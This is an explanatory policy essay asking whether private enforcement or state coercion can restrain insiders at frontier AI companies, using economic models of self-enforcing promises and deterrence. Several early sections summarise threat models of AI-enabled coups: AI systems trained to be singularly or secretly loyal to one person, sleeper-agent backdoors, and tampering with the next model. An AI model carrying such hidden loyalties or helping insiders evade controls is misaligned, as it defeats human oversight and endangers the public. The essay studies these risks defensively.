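# Can Private Enforcement Replace State Coercion in Restraining Insiders at Frontier AI Companies?

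## The question: who can hold insiders at AI companies to the rules

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They are businesses, not government bodies, and their engineers and executives decide how to train the systems, who may use them and what the computers run. An insider is anyone whose position gives them trusted access to a company's models, code, computing power or security systems, from a junior engineer who can edit training code to the chief executive.

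Rules for insiders at AI companies can be enforced privately or by the state. Private ordering means making and enforcing rules through reputation, contract terms, refusal to deal, insurance conditions, audits and industry bodies. State coercion means enforcement by public authorities, which can search, arrest, imprison, license and order a company to stop. Most industries have both, and nobody needs to know which one makes people comply. The difference may matter a great deal at a frontier AI company, because insiders there may come to hold decisive technology, meaning technology that could let whoever controls it overpower rivals or a government. Someone about to gain that much power may not care about a bad reference or a lawsuit. The question is whether private ordering can restrain such a person or whether state coercion is necessary.

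### What an insider can reach

The most obvious target is the weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that makes up the finished model. Someone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without the company. They can often cheaply strip out its safeguards too, as the policy analyst Dean Ball notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An insider with access to the training process can change the model that everyone else will go on using, which a thief cannot do.

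Insiders also have access to the company's internal computing power and the models that run on it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, argues that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, and that some may only ever be used there. Employees get "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could probably run millions or even billions of copies of a system at once, if such systems match the human brain in efficiency by then.

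Stolen weights hurt the company and help a competitor or a foreign government, but businesses have long dealt with stolen secrets. Forethought worries that an insider could use the technology to take power, even through a coup.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, but all of them needed soldiers who would follow orders. In mature democracies, soldiers stay loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same, so coup attempts are rare. Forethought names three ways in which advanced AI could remove that check.

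An AI workforce could answer to one leader. Once AI systems can replace staff, whoever directs them no longer has to persuade people who might refuse. Forethought calls AI systems "singularly loyal" if they are trained to follow one person's orders ahead of anyone else's. A company could end up with such systems gradually. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction, after management argues that further ethical limits would hurt productivity. The system then complies when someone asks it to tamper with the next model.

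The loyalty could also be secret. A model might pass its tests and work normally for a ministry or an army, yet serve one person's interests when that person called on it. Researchers have built small "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, though Forethought considered the deception that training could produce in 2025 basic and easy to detect. The danger grows once AI systems do the AI research, because a chief executive could then have them do the tampering with no colleague there to notice, and each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the one it helps build.

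Or a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest capabilities in weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy. This wouldn't require an army to adopt AI. Companies already run models internally for months before release. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably restrict access further, even among staff, while the people at the top can demand an exemption. Restrictions adopted for safety can therefore leave very few people with access. Exclusive access also makes it easier to give models secret loyalties, because the person with the best AI researchers is well placed to hide a loyalty that nobody else's tools can find.

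All of this rests on arguments and scenarios, and no such incident has occurred. Forethought acknowledges that AI would have to be much more capable than it was in April 2025, and that the two loyalty risks also require governments and armies to give AI systems real work. But who could stop a coup matters even if a coup is unlikely, and insiders could use much of the same access for theft or sabotage.

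### Insider controls and race pressure

Insider controls are rules and technical measures that limit what insiders can do alone and record what they do. These are the main ones, mostly from Forethought's list:

- Access limits give people only the models, code and machines that their work requires, and Stix and colleagues would sort staff into tiers, possibly with security clearances.
- Two-person approval means that nobody can open an unguarded model or copy the weights until a second person agrees.
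- Separation of duties divides the training of a model among several teams, so that no single team controls every stage.
- Code review puts every change to the training code in front of several people.
- Logging records who used which model and for what, and reviewers go through the records afterwards.
- A digital fingerprint, a short code that the company computes from the weights right after training and stores in several places, shows whether anyone has altered the model since.
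- Independent audits let outsiders search a model for hidden objectives, ideally with access to its internals, training data and code.
- Whistleblower channels, with protection from retaliation, give employees a way to report what the other measures miss.

Forethought concedes that many such measures slow research or create legal risk, which matters because the companies are racing. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the company already ahead gains most when AI automates AI research, so a small lead can grow into a large one. Suppose that a full set of controls slows a company's research by 5 percent. If every rival adopts the same controls and slows equally, nobody loses ground. A company that adopts them alone falls about 18 days behind in a year, and that gap may compound. Race pressure is the resulting incentive for each company to skimp on precautions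 it would accept if its rivals did too. Stix and colleagues add that the race may lead companies to release less and keep more in-house, which leaves outsiders with less to inspect.

### Rogue employees and leaders

A rogue employee acts against the company, for example by copying the model weights to sell them or secretly changing the training code. Management wants to catch this person, and it controls access and the logs and can dismiss people. These controls suit the case well, and the main uncertainty is whether the company has installed them.

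Leaders are harder to restrain because they have authority over the controls. A chief executive can ask for unmonitored access, overrule the second approver or replace the head of security. Forethought considers insiders, especially senior executives, the most significant security threat, and doubts that employees could refuse a chief executive who insisted on unrestricted access. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has voiced a similar worry. In a January 2026 essay, he named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later, Fortune (2026) quoted him as uneasy about how much power had gathered "almost overnight, almost by accident" around a few company leaders.

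Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, but still thinks they are useful. Some, such as government oversight, involve other parties, so a chief executive cannot cancel them alone. Forethought also guesses, reasonably, that many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. If so, controls that keep the opportunity from arising could prevent most attempts, even if a determined leader could dismantle them.

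### How outside pressure reaches a person

Customers, insurers and regulators mostly deal with a company, while the harm comes from an individual insider. Sanctions can target either one. The insider can be dismissed, lose equity, have to pay damages or go to prison. A company with weak insider controls can lose customers, insurance, staff or legal permission to operate.

A sanction on the company restrains an insider only if it makes the company install and enforce real controls, and those controls then stop or deter the insider. Suppose a bank that buys AI services threatens to leave unless the AI company logs all access to its weights. An engineer who plans to copy the weights loses almost nothing if the bank leaves, so the threat restrains the engineer only if the company turns on the logging, somebody reads the logs, and the engineer would lose something that matters if caught. If either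 step is very unlikely to work, the sanction will probably fail however reliable the other step is. With made-up numbers, if the pressure moves the company with probability 0.7 and the resulting controls stop the insider with probability 0.6, the sanction works with probability 0.42.

With leaders, both steps depend on the same person, because whoever decides how the company responds to the bank is also someone the controls should bind. A chief executive with a large shareholding has a financial stake in keeping a big customer. But the easiest response may be to adopt controls that bind everyone except the chief executive, and the bank might never find out.

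Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulation should apply to the large companies at the frontier, not to particular models, and that it could then cover matters such as the handling of algorithmic secrets and monitoring for sabotage by insiders. Putting the duty on the company is sensible because the company controls access to its systems, but the company would still have to hold its own insiders to the rules. Prosecutors can charge an insider directly under criminal law, but they need evidence, and the evidence of who copied what will often be in the company's own logs.

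### Three degrees of enforcement

Enforcement of a rule can depend on the state to varying degrees. Purely private enforcement does not involve the state at all. A company can dismiss an engineer, other firms can decline to hire that engineer, a customer can go elsewhere, and an industry body can expel a member. The harshest penalty is to stop dealing with the offender, which is a real threat as long as the offender still wants something from those imposing it.

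Private contracts that civil courts enforce include confidentiality agreements, share grants that an employee forfeits for misconduct, insurance policies, and agreements that give a customer the right to audit. People usually call this private enforcement, but it is partly public. The parties write the terms, but a judge can order payment or forbid an act, and state officers will seize assets if the loser refuses to pay. Tort claims, in which a wrongfully injured person sues for damages, go through the same courts, and Ball calls tort liability America's current default for governing frontier AI development. The usual remedy is money, which is a weak deterrent for someone who has none or expects soon not to need any.

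Criminal law is the strongest form of state coercion. It lets the state search a home, arrest a suspect before any verdict and imprison someone whom damages would not deter. Licensing and orders to stop are also state coercion, though they usually apply to the company. The state can also set a penalty for use if a private rule fails, which is called a legal backstop.

### The two positions

The best-known advocates of private governance still give government a role. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argue that legislatures and agencies cannot turn broad legal duties into technical requirements fast enough. They add that industry has the technical skill, but if it writes the standards, people whom voters cannot remove are making choices about values. They propose that governments set the outcomes and require companies to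 buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which would compete over how best to achieve those outcomes.

Under Ball's version, companies could choose private certification and in return get protection from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. He argues mainly against a single government regulator. Interest groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers and media companies, could use such a body to slow the technology down. Agencies adopt new tools late, and Congress may underfund them even when both parties support the mission, as Ball says it has done with the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Companies would also hesitate to share sensitive information with a regulator that might use it against them. Ball still wants a government commission to license the private bodies and revoke their licences, and he calls the scheme a hybrid. Like Clark, he now has an employer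 with a stake in the matter. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead a team at OpenAI on frontier policy and internal governance.

On the other side, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues in The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that only public authority is credible for the gravest risks. He says private governance mostly acts after the fact. It exposes a reckless company to lawsuits, but gives nobody the legal power to stop a deployment. The threat of a lawsuit also assumes that a developer is afraid of losing money. AI developers often say they are about to transform the world, and if they believe it, they expect to become so rich and powerful that a long court case would hardly matter to them. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht shares Ball's overall vision but sees its limits in transformative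 AI. He would accept private governance alongside a stronger state.

Leading companies have also asked for public rules. Amodei wrote in a January essay that the commercial race will make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI systems acting on their own, and that legislation is the only solution. Lockwood reproduces the passage in online notes on the essay. By June Amodei wanted mandatory testing, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI wrote in a 2026 blueprint for federal law that democratic governments, not private companies alone, must ultimately set the rules and the means of accountability. But relying on the state also carries a serious risk, because a state strong enough to restrain a chief executive has insiders who could misuse its power. Forethought lists heads of state alongside company executives as the most likely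 leaders of an AI-enabled coup, and warns that putting frontier AI into one central project could raise the risk.

Most of this debate is about products and how customers use them, and it rarely discusses insiders. Leicht's point about money applies easily to insiders and is probably stronger for them, because a company has to consider shareholders, lenders and next year's sales, whereas one person within reach of decisive technology risks a job, some shares and a reputation. Ball's objections apply less well, because they concern regulators who must write technical standards for a fast-moving field, and a prosecutor can charge an engineer with stealing weights without writing any. One can therefore consistently want private bodies to design the controls and the state to punish the people who break them. On insiders, the two sides disagree about how much private bodies could do if the threat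 of punishment were weak or missing.

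## Economic models of promises that enforce themselves

Economists have modelled the extreme case, in which the state does not punish broken promises. A supplier promises good quality, no court will hear a complaint, and a disappointed buyer can only stop buying. The supplier can still have reason to keep the promise, and the models give fairly exact conditions for when it does. The same conditions apply to an AI company that promises its customers to maintain controls on insiders, so the models also indicate when the company would break that promise.

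### When keeping a promise pays

Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980) describes an agreement that no outsider enforces. Each party decides alone whether to continue, and stops if the gain from stopping today exceeds the present value of what it expects from continuing. Telser's 1987 book chapter of the same title adds that a wronged party's only remedy is to end the relationship once it discovers the breach.

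Four quantities turn this into a formula:

- G is the one-time gain from breaking the promise.
- v is the yearly profit from the relationship, above what the party could earn without it.
- δ (delta) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. It is the value today of a dollar due in a year, and it also allows for the chance that the relationship will have ended by then for some other reason.
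- p is the probability that the others find out about the breach and stop dealing.

Next year's profit is worth δv today, the following year's is worth δ²v, and so on. Call the value of the whole stream V. A year from now the party will collect v and have the same stream ahead of it, so V = δ(v + V), which gives V = δv / (1 − δ). The party loses V only if somebody finds out, so its expected loss is pV. It keeps its word if

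G < p × δv / (1 − δ).

V depends heavily on the discount factor, δ. At an interest rate of 5 percent, with no other risk to the relationship, V equals 20 years of profit. If δ is 0.5, perhaps because the party may soon not need the relationship, V equals only one year of profit.

### A profit worth protecting

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that a bad reputation may cost a firm nothing. In their model, buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, but they share everything they learn afterwards, so a firm that cheats one buyer loses them all. Firms still cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making the good version. An honest firm then earns nothing extra on future sales, so v is zero and losing its customers does not reduce its profit. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the worst quality.

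The solution is for buyers to pay more. A price above cost earns an honest firm a premium on every future sale, and the firm stays honest if those premiums are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. At 5 percent interest, a premium of $5 million a year just offsets a one-time gain of $100 million. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money". The premium attracts competitors, who cannot undercut it because buyers would distrust a lower price. They instead spend on advertising and shop fittings, which act as collateral because they lose their value if customers leave.

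A price war between AI companies would therefore weaken their promises. But Klein and Leffler point out that a growing firm needs a smaller premium, because it has more future sales to lose, and most frontier AI companies expect to grow fast. A firm with many products also needs a smaller premium, provided customers would abandon all of them if it broke a promise. Google, for example, sells many products besides AI models.

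The same reasoning applies to individuals. Klein and Leffler cite Adam Smith's remark that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workmen because people trusted them with precious metals. An engineer whose job pays much better than the next best job available also has a v to lose.

For some goods, no price premium is high enough to keep a seller honest. If a seller can cheat by expanding output enormously at almost no cost, a higher price increases the gain from cheating more than the gain from honesty. Klein and Leffler give the example of money, where printing another note costs almost nothing. A private issuer could therefore gain hugely by overprinting, and governments generally issue money themselves.

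### An AI company deciding whether to keep its controls

Suppose an AI company earns $200 million a year from customers who insist on logging and two-person approval. It could quietly drop these controls for a year, which would save money and speed up its research, but there is a 50% chance that customers would find out and leave. These figures are invented.

| Situation | G | δ | V | Expected loss, pV | Does the promise hold? |
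|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | $100 million | 0.8 | $800 million | $400 million | Yes |
| A rival close behind | $250 million | 0.6 | $300 million | $150 million | No |
| A decisive lead near | $10 billion | 0.1 | $22 million | $11 million | No |

In ordinary competition, the company keeps its controls because the customers are worth much more than the saving. When a rival is close behind, G rises because a few weeks of extra research speed are worth more, and δ falls because the rival may take the customers anyway. The company then gains by cheating, unless detection improves enough. If p rose to 0.9, the expected loss would be $270 million, which would again exceed the gain.

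When a decisive lead is near, detection no longer deters the company from breaking its promise. A 5 percent chance of something worth $200 billion is worth $10 billion. The company will probably soon stop needing these customers, so δ is tiny, and it would lose only $22 million even if they were certain to find out. The customers would have to bring in more than $90 billion a year to hold the company to its promise. Even restoring δ to 0.8 would not be enough, because V would be only $800 million.

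This is the last-round problem, in which cooperation breaks down because a party expects a gain so large that it no longer needs future dealings. In the textbook version, the game has a known final date. Klein and Leffler explain that a firm in its last period has no future sales to lose, so it cheats, and buyers who know this pay only for the worst quality. The period before it then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so cooperation unravels back to the start. But trust can survive if buyers know only that the firm will end some day. Those who buy in a firm's last period lose, but buyers can still gain on average from trusting.

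Nobody knows when, if ever, an AI company might come within reach of a decisive lead, so promises need not break down today. But a gain on average offers little reassurance if a single breach in the last round could give someone power over everyone else. The company will also probably see that round coming before its customers do, because it tests its models first. A promise is therefore most useful if the company makes it early, while it still benefits from keeping it, and in a form that is hard to undo later.

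The same inequality applies to an insider acting alone, but with personal figures. If δ is 0.8 and p is 0.5, an engineer who earns $500,000 a year more than in the next best job would lose $2 million by losing the job, which makes the expected loss $1 million. A thief's offer of $5 million for the weights would far exceed that. For this person, the last round can come long before the company nears a decisive lead.

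### How a record-keeper lets strangers punish cheats

In the models so far, either the victims punish a breach or everyone hears of it at once. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked how medieval merchants could trust strangers they might never meet again. They started from a simple exchange in which two honest traders each earn 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner takes a loss. If both cheat, neither earns anything.

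Traders who constantly change partners can still keep each other honest, provided everyone knows who cheated last time. A cheater's next partner punishes them, and anyone who fails to punish a cheater is punished too. But Milgrom and colleagues proved that if no two traders ever meet twice and none knows a partner's past, every trader cheats every time.

A record-keeper can restore honesty without any power to compel. In their model, a private judge known as the law merchant works as follows:

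1. Before trading, each trader pays a fee, Q, to ask whether the partner has an unpaid judgment. If so, nobody trades honestly with that partner.
2. A trader who is honest and gets cheated can complain, at a cost, but only after having paid to ask.
3. The judge investigates and awards damages.
4. The cheat may refuse to pay, but the judge then records the unpaid judgment for all later partners to find.

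Each trader follows the system's rules out of self-interest. Traders ask the judge about a partner's record because they otherwise have no right to complain, victims complain because they expect damages, and cheats pay because an unpaid judgment shuts them out of honest trade. The judge only has to keep a list of unpaid judgments, which is much less work than telling everyone about every deal.

But private damages must be at least α − 1, the extra profit from cheating, and at most (1 − Q)δ / (1 − δ), the value of all future honest trade after fees, because a cheat who owes more than that will leave rather than pay. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, the fee for asking is a third of an honest trader's profit, and δ is 0.9. The minimum and maximum are then both about 6, so the system only just works. If cheating paid eight times as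 much as honest trade, no award would work.

States later took over most of this enforcement. Milgrom and colleagues think the main benefit was saving traders the cost of checking each other's records. They also note that a state can seize property or jail people who refuse to pay. I would give that power more weight than the savings when a party is near its last round, because damages would no longer be limited by the value of the party's future trade.

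An industry body could keep a similar register of AI companies that have not remedied a breach, or of insiders dismissed for one. But a medieval merchant could see when he had received bad cloth, whereas a bank may not notice if its AI supplier stops logging access to the model's weights. The record-keeper therefore could not rely on complaints and would have to look for breaches itself.

The record-keeper would also have to be honest. Milgrom and colleagues show that a judge's attempt to extort honest traders can fail, because traders expect that paying one bribe will lead to more demands, so they refuse. They find it harder to stop a cheat from paying the judge to hide an unpaid judgment. The economist Avinash Dixit models a related danger, in which a seller of information takes money to let one trader cheat another. In his lecture notes *Economic Governance 2* (2007), he derives the fee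 that keeps such a seller honest, which each period must at least equal the interest on the gain from one double-cross. This fee is the same kind of premium that Klein and Leffler describe, but it goes to the record-keeper.

### Why private order weakens as a group grows

Private punishment also depends on how far news travels. Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, places traders around a circle. Neighbours meet more often, distant traders gain more from dealing with each other, and news of cheating is less likely to reach traders farther away. Each trader meets one partner in each of two periods, and a trader who cheats the first partner may suffer if the second has heard about it.

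If the circle of traders is small, everyone is honest. Beyond a critical size, traders are honest only with fairly close neighbours, and the distance over which honesty holds usually shrinks as the circle grows. News of cheating is less likely to reach people who would have punished it, because newcomers now stand between them and the victim. A cheat also risks losing profitable deals with the newcomers, which encourages honesty, but in Dixit's calculations the first effect is stronger for plausible values. Outside enforcement, which costs the same per trader at any size, becomes worthwhile only in a large group. Medium-sized groups do worst, because they are too large to police themselves and too small for courts to be worth the cost.

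The small number of frontier AI companies seems to favour private order, but secrecy inside them greatly slows the spread of news, and distance in Dixit's model can stand for anything that does so. The companies also have thousands of insiders and far more customers, most of whom will never hear why a particular engineer left.

Having few companies also makes punishment harder. In *Two-Tier Market Institutions* (2004), Dixit notes that the people who are supposed to shun a cheat often gain by dealing with him. A bank that boycotts the maker of the best AI model loses access to that model. Dixit (2009) describes how a medieval ruler who had wronged merchants could break their boycott by offering some of them special deals, so the merchants had to boycott anyone who accepted. An AI company could try the same with discounts or early access. However, people may punish more readily than the economic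 models imply. Dixit cites experiments in which people punish antisocial behaviour even at considerable loss to themselves.

State enforcement can weaken private promises. If customers can fall back on a contract that courts enforce, they may keep dealing with a company that broke an informal promise, so the company loses less by breaking it. Dixit's notes show that a partial improvement in the courts can undermine private cooperation in this way.

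### What the models take for granted

In all these models, the people who punish a breach keep their freedom and bargaining power after it happens. Klein and Leffler leave out courts that enforce contracts, but they explicitly assume a government that protects property, so that buyers choose whom to deal with and nobody can steal. An insider who copies the weights is stealing, and one who used decisive technology to seize power could take away everyone else's choice of whom to deal with. The case for self-enforcing promises therefore does not extend to the gravest things an insider could do, whatever numbers one puts into the inequality.

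Klein and Leffler also assume that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Many real managers do value it, so the models may overstate the risk of ordinary breaches. But anyone who treats the models as forecasts will overestimate how reliably promises are kept, because the models prove only that honesty can be stable. In the same repeated games, it is usually just as stable for everyone to cheat.

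A model also cannot supply the values of G, p or δ at a real company. MacLeod, surveying research on contract enforcement, finds that the efficiency of reputation depends heavily on what the parties are exchanging. Even the Champagne fairs, the medieval markets that inspired Milgrom and colleagues, may not fit their model. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, conclude that public institutions enforced contracts there. If they are right, the fairs are not an example of the theorems about private judges, though the theorems remain true.

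## Economic models of how far any punishment can deter

When others stop dealing with someone, that person loses at most what the future dealings would have been worth. State penalties are also limited, because a court cannot collect more money than an offender has and a prison sentence cannot outlast the offender's life. Economists have modelled these limits, and insiders at AI companies could reach them quite easily.

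### The chance of punishment times its size

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats crime as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from spending their time on something else. An offender's expected utility is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where Y is the income from the offence, p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment in money terms and U is the value that the person puts on a given income. For someone who is risk neutral, meaning that only the average outcome matters to them, this comes to Y − pf. If we write G for the gain and F for the punishment, the threat deters such a person when

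G < p × F.

This is the previous section's condition for keeping a promise, with a punishment in place of lost business. The punishment can be prison as well as a fine. Becker converts a prison term into money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value the prisoner puts on freedom. Prison therefore costs more to people who could earn more outside, such as AI engineers.

A risk-neutral offender responds only to the expected fine, p times F, so a 10 percent chance of losing $1 million deters as well as a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million. Raising the chance of conviction requires more police, judges and juries, whereas raising the fine costs society almost nothing, because a fine only moves money from one person to another. The cheapest policy would therefore seem to be to convict very few offenders and fine them enormously.

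Becker shows that this policy fails if offenders like risk, because they then respond more to a rise in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment. Early estimates from American crime data suggested that offenders do behave this way. An insider who would risk their career and possibly life in prison to seize power probably likes risk more than most people do. The policy also requires enormous punishments, which are often impossible to impose.

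### When the harm exceeds what the offender owns

Someone is judgment-proof if they cannot pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause an accident that costs $100,000. This person will act exactly as if the accident cost $30,000, because that is the most a court can take. If H is the harm and A is the offender's assets, liability deters only when

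G < p × min(H, A),

where min(H, A) means whichever of the two is smaller. Once H exceeds A, a larger award adds nothing.

The table shows what share of the harm a hypothetical engineer with $20 million and a hypothetical company worth $500 billion could each pay for.

| Harm | Engineer with $20 million | Company worth $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100% | 100% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 100% |
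| $5 trillion | 0.0004% | 10% |

If the engineer has a 50 percent chance of getting caught and having to pay, the expected penalty is $10 million, whether the harm is $20 million or $5 trillion. That would deter the engineer from selling the model's weights for $5 million, but not for $15 million. In the previous section's example, the threat of losing a job was not enough to deter the $5 million sale.

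The company has far more to lose, and for most harms it could pay in full. Trout (2025), who works at a company that insures AI, notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that for firms with large assets the problem really arises only with large catastrophes. Trout adds that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of firms taking less care because they could not pay. For the $5 trillion harm, our company would expect to lose $250 billion at the same 50 percent chance, a twentieth of the harm. Even that is probably too high, because a company's market value is mostly a forecast of its profits, which would shrink just as the victims were trying to collect.

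A company that can't pay for a catastrophe will also spend too little on preventing one. Suppose that logging and two-person approval cost $8 million and cut the chance of a $5 billion harm from 2 percent to 1 percent. They would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so they are worth installing. But an AI company with only $500 million to lose would save $5 million in expected liability, so it would not install them.

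That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the company pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If a court would accept the controls as sufficient care, they would remove the company's whole expected liability, which is 2 percent of $500 million, or $10 million, so the company would spend the $8 million on them. Shavell proves more generally that a negligence rule can lead parties to take proper care even if they could not pay for all the harm. But courts would have to know which controls to require, and the rule would not deter an engineer who steals on purpose.

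### Replies that look for more money

The law could make the employer pay when the engineer lacks enough assets. Shavell thinks this reduces risk to the extent that the employer has assets and can control what the employee does. In our example, employer liability raises the amount at stake from $20 million to $500 billion. But the engineer's own expected penalty does not change, so employer liability works only through the company's controls and is much better suited to restraining a rogue engineer than to restraining the chief executive. Courts also usually hold employers liable only for acts within the scope of the job, which may exclude a theft.

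The law could also require insurance, but insurers do not cover deliberate attacks by the policyholder. Trout concedes that insurers "will never replace the police".

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. Suppose the $5 trillion catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is $5 billion a year. If the company pays only after the catastrophe, its expected loss is at most $500 million a year, because it has only $500 billion. But if such near misses are a hundred times as common as catastrophes, damages of $50 billion for each one would raise the company's expected cost to the full $5 billion.

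This is a good answer to the problem of assets, at least for a company, but it works only if near misses come to light. There are often witnesses when a car nearly causes a pile-up, but an insider's failed attempt to alter a model may appear only in the company's own logs, and the prospect of a $50 billion award gives the company a strong reason to keep quiet. Someone outside the company would also need to have been harmed in order to sue, and a failed attempt may not have harmed anyone.

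Punitive damages work better against offenders who might not get caught than against those who can't pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize economists for treating these two problems as one. If only one offender in ten is caught, a court can restore deterrence by awarding ten times the harm. But the engineer with $20 million can pay ten times the harm only if the harm is $2 million or less.

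### Prison, and the limit on prison

Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, explains why the state should use prison only when the fine needed to deter an offender exceeds their assets. Prison is expensive because the public pays for the guards and the prisoner stops working. If an offender could pay a larger fine, the state could raise the fine, shorten the sentence and deter just as many people at lower cost. The fine needed to deter someone is G / p, the gain from the offence divided by the probability of detection, so it is largest for offences that bring a big gain and are hard to detect.

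If the engineer who could sell the weights for $15 million has a 50 percent chance of being punished, the fine needed to deter the sale is just over $30 million, but the engineer has only $20 million. Suppose ten years in prison would be as bad for the engineer as losing another $30 million. Taking the $20 million and adding the prison sentence would then amount to a $50 million punishment. The expected punishment would be $25 million, which is more than the sale would bring in, so the engineer would have good reason to refuse.

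No employer, customer or industry body can lawfully imprison anyone. Prison also keeps the offender away from the company's computers.

But state punishment has a limit too. Suppose that life imprisonment is as bad for the engineer as losing $230 million. If the state also takes the engineer's savings, the worst available punishment is as bad as losing $250 million. At a 50 percent chance of conviction, it cannot deter anyone with these preferences from an offence that brings more than $125 million. The state can deter more lucrative offences only by catching a larger share of offenders.

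### When to regulate before any harm occurs

Liability and most criminal penalties come after the act. Safety regulation applies earlier, by telling a company what precautions to take whether or not anything has gone wrong. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors for choosing between liability and regulation:

- Knowledge of the risk favours liability if private parties understand their activity better than an official could. AI companies generally do know their own systems better.
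- Inability to pay favours regulation, because liability loses its force once the harm exceeds the assets.
- The chance of escaping a lawsuit also favours regulation. Victims of a secretly altered model might never learn who altered it, or that anyone had.
- Administrative costs often favour liability, because courts deal only with the cases in which harm occurred, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

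Liability probably works well enough for a small leak of customer data, because the company can pay, it knows how to prevent the leak, and the customers will sue. For an insider who might take control of decisive technology, inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit matter far more than administrative costs. The companies' better knowledge is still a reason to let them or private bodies work out the technical details of the controls, but it is a weak reason to rely on lawsuits after the harm is done.

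Shavell points out in the 1986 article that regulation is only as good as the authority's ability to write suitable rules. A company that obeys the rules also doesn't have to pay for the harm that remains likely, so it may still do too much of the risky activity. An AI company could install every required control and then build a dangerous system it would have avoided if it had to bear the full expected cost.

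### What goes wrong when private parties do the enforcing

In the models above, someone is always willing to catch the offender, but private enforcers need a reason to do so. In a 1975 article on the private enforcement of law, William Landes and Richard Posner considered the obvious reason, which is that enforcers keep the fines from the offenders they catch.

Their main worry was too much enforcement. In Becker's model, the state can save money by setting a high fine and catching few people. Private enforcers would undo this saving, because a higher fine makes each offender more valuable to catch and so draws in more enforcers. The chance of conviction would rise along with the fine, and society would spend too much on enforcement. A public agency can avoid this by limiting its spending even when fines are high.

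With judgment-proof offenders, the same incentive produces too little enforcement. Suppose it costs $30 million to prove that our engineer copied the weights, and the most anyone can recover is $20 million. A private enforcer working for the fine wouldn't take the case, even if the theft put trillions of dollars at risk. The company might investigate to protect its secrets, but it might also decide not to, to avoid embarrassment, and its leaders won't pay for an investigation of themselves. A public prosecutor could still bring the case, because it doesn't need to make a profit.

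Private enforcers can also take money to stay silent, as Milgrom and colleagues' private judge could. An investigator who works for a share of a $20 million recovery will be tempted by $25 million from someone who expects to gain billions. Public officials take bribes too, but they can go to prison for it, and other officials can pursue the case.

### A successful seizure of power cancels the punishment

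All of these formulas also omit a weakness in the state's threat. A thief who sells model weights can still be arrested years later, unless the thief has fled abroad. But someone who succeeds in seizing power controls the police and the courts, or can at least defy them, so the punishment matters only if the attempt fails.

Let s be the chance that the attempt succeeds, and q the chance that the state catches and punishes the person if it fails. The person expects to gain s × G and to lose (1 − s) × q × F. The threat deters the attempt only if

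G < ((1 − s) / s) × q × F.

The table uses the maximum punishment of $250 million from the prison example and assumes that the state punishes 80 percent of failed attempts. The last column shows results for a punishment twice as bad.

| Chance of success | Largest gain that the threat deters | With twice the punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.8 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 20% | $800 million | $1.6 billion |
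| 50% | $200 million | $400 million |
| 90% | $22 million | $44 million |

Cutting the chance of success from 50 percent to 5 percent deters as much as making the punishment 19 times worse. Reducing the chance of success by a given percentage always deters more than making the punishment worse by the same percentage, because it makes the gain less likely and the punishment more likely. At a 50 percent chance of success, for example, making the punishment 10 percent worse raises the largest deterrable gain by 10 percent, while cutting the chance of success by 10 percent, to 45 percent, raises it by 22 percent. Prevention also remains an option if the state is already using the worst punishment it has.

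The previous section valued success at $200 billion for a company. If an insider values it as highly, the threat of life imprisonment deters the attempt only if the chance of success is below about 1 in 1,000. If the only penalty is a private one, the loss of a job worth $2 million, the chance has to be below about 1 in 125,000. These figures depend on invented values, and nobody knows what seizing power is worth to someone who would try it. But the gain, unlike the punishment, may have no maximum, and if it is large enough, restraining insiders depends almost entirely on prevention.

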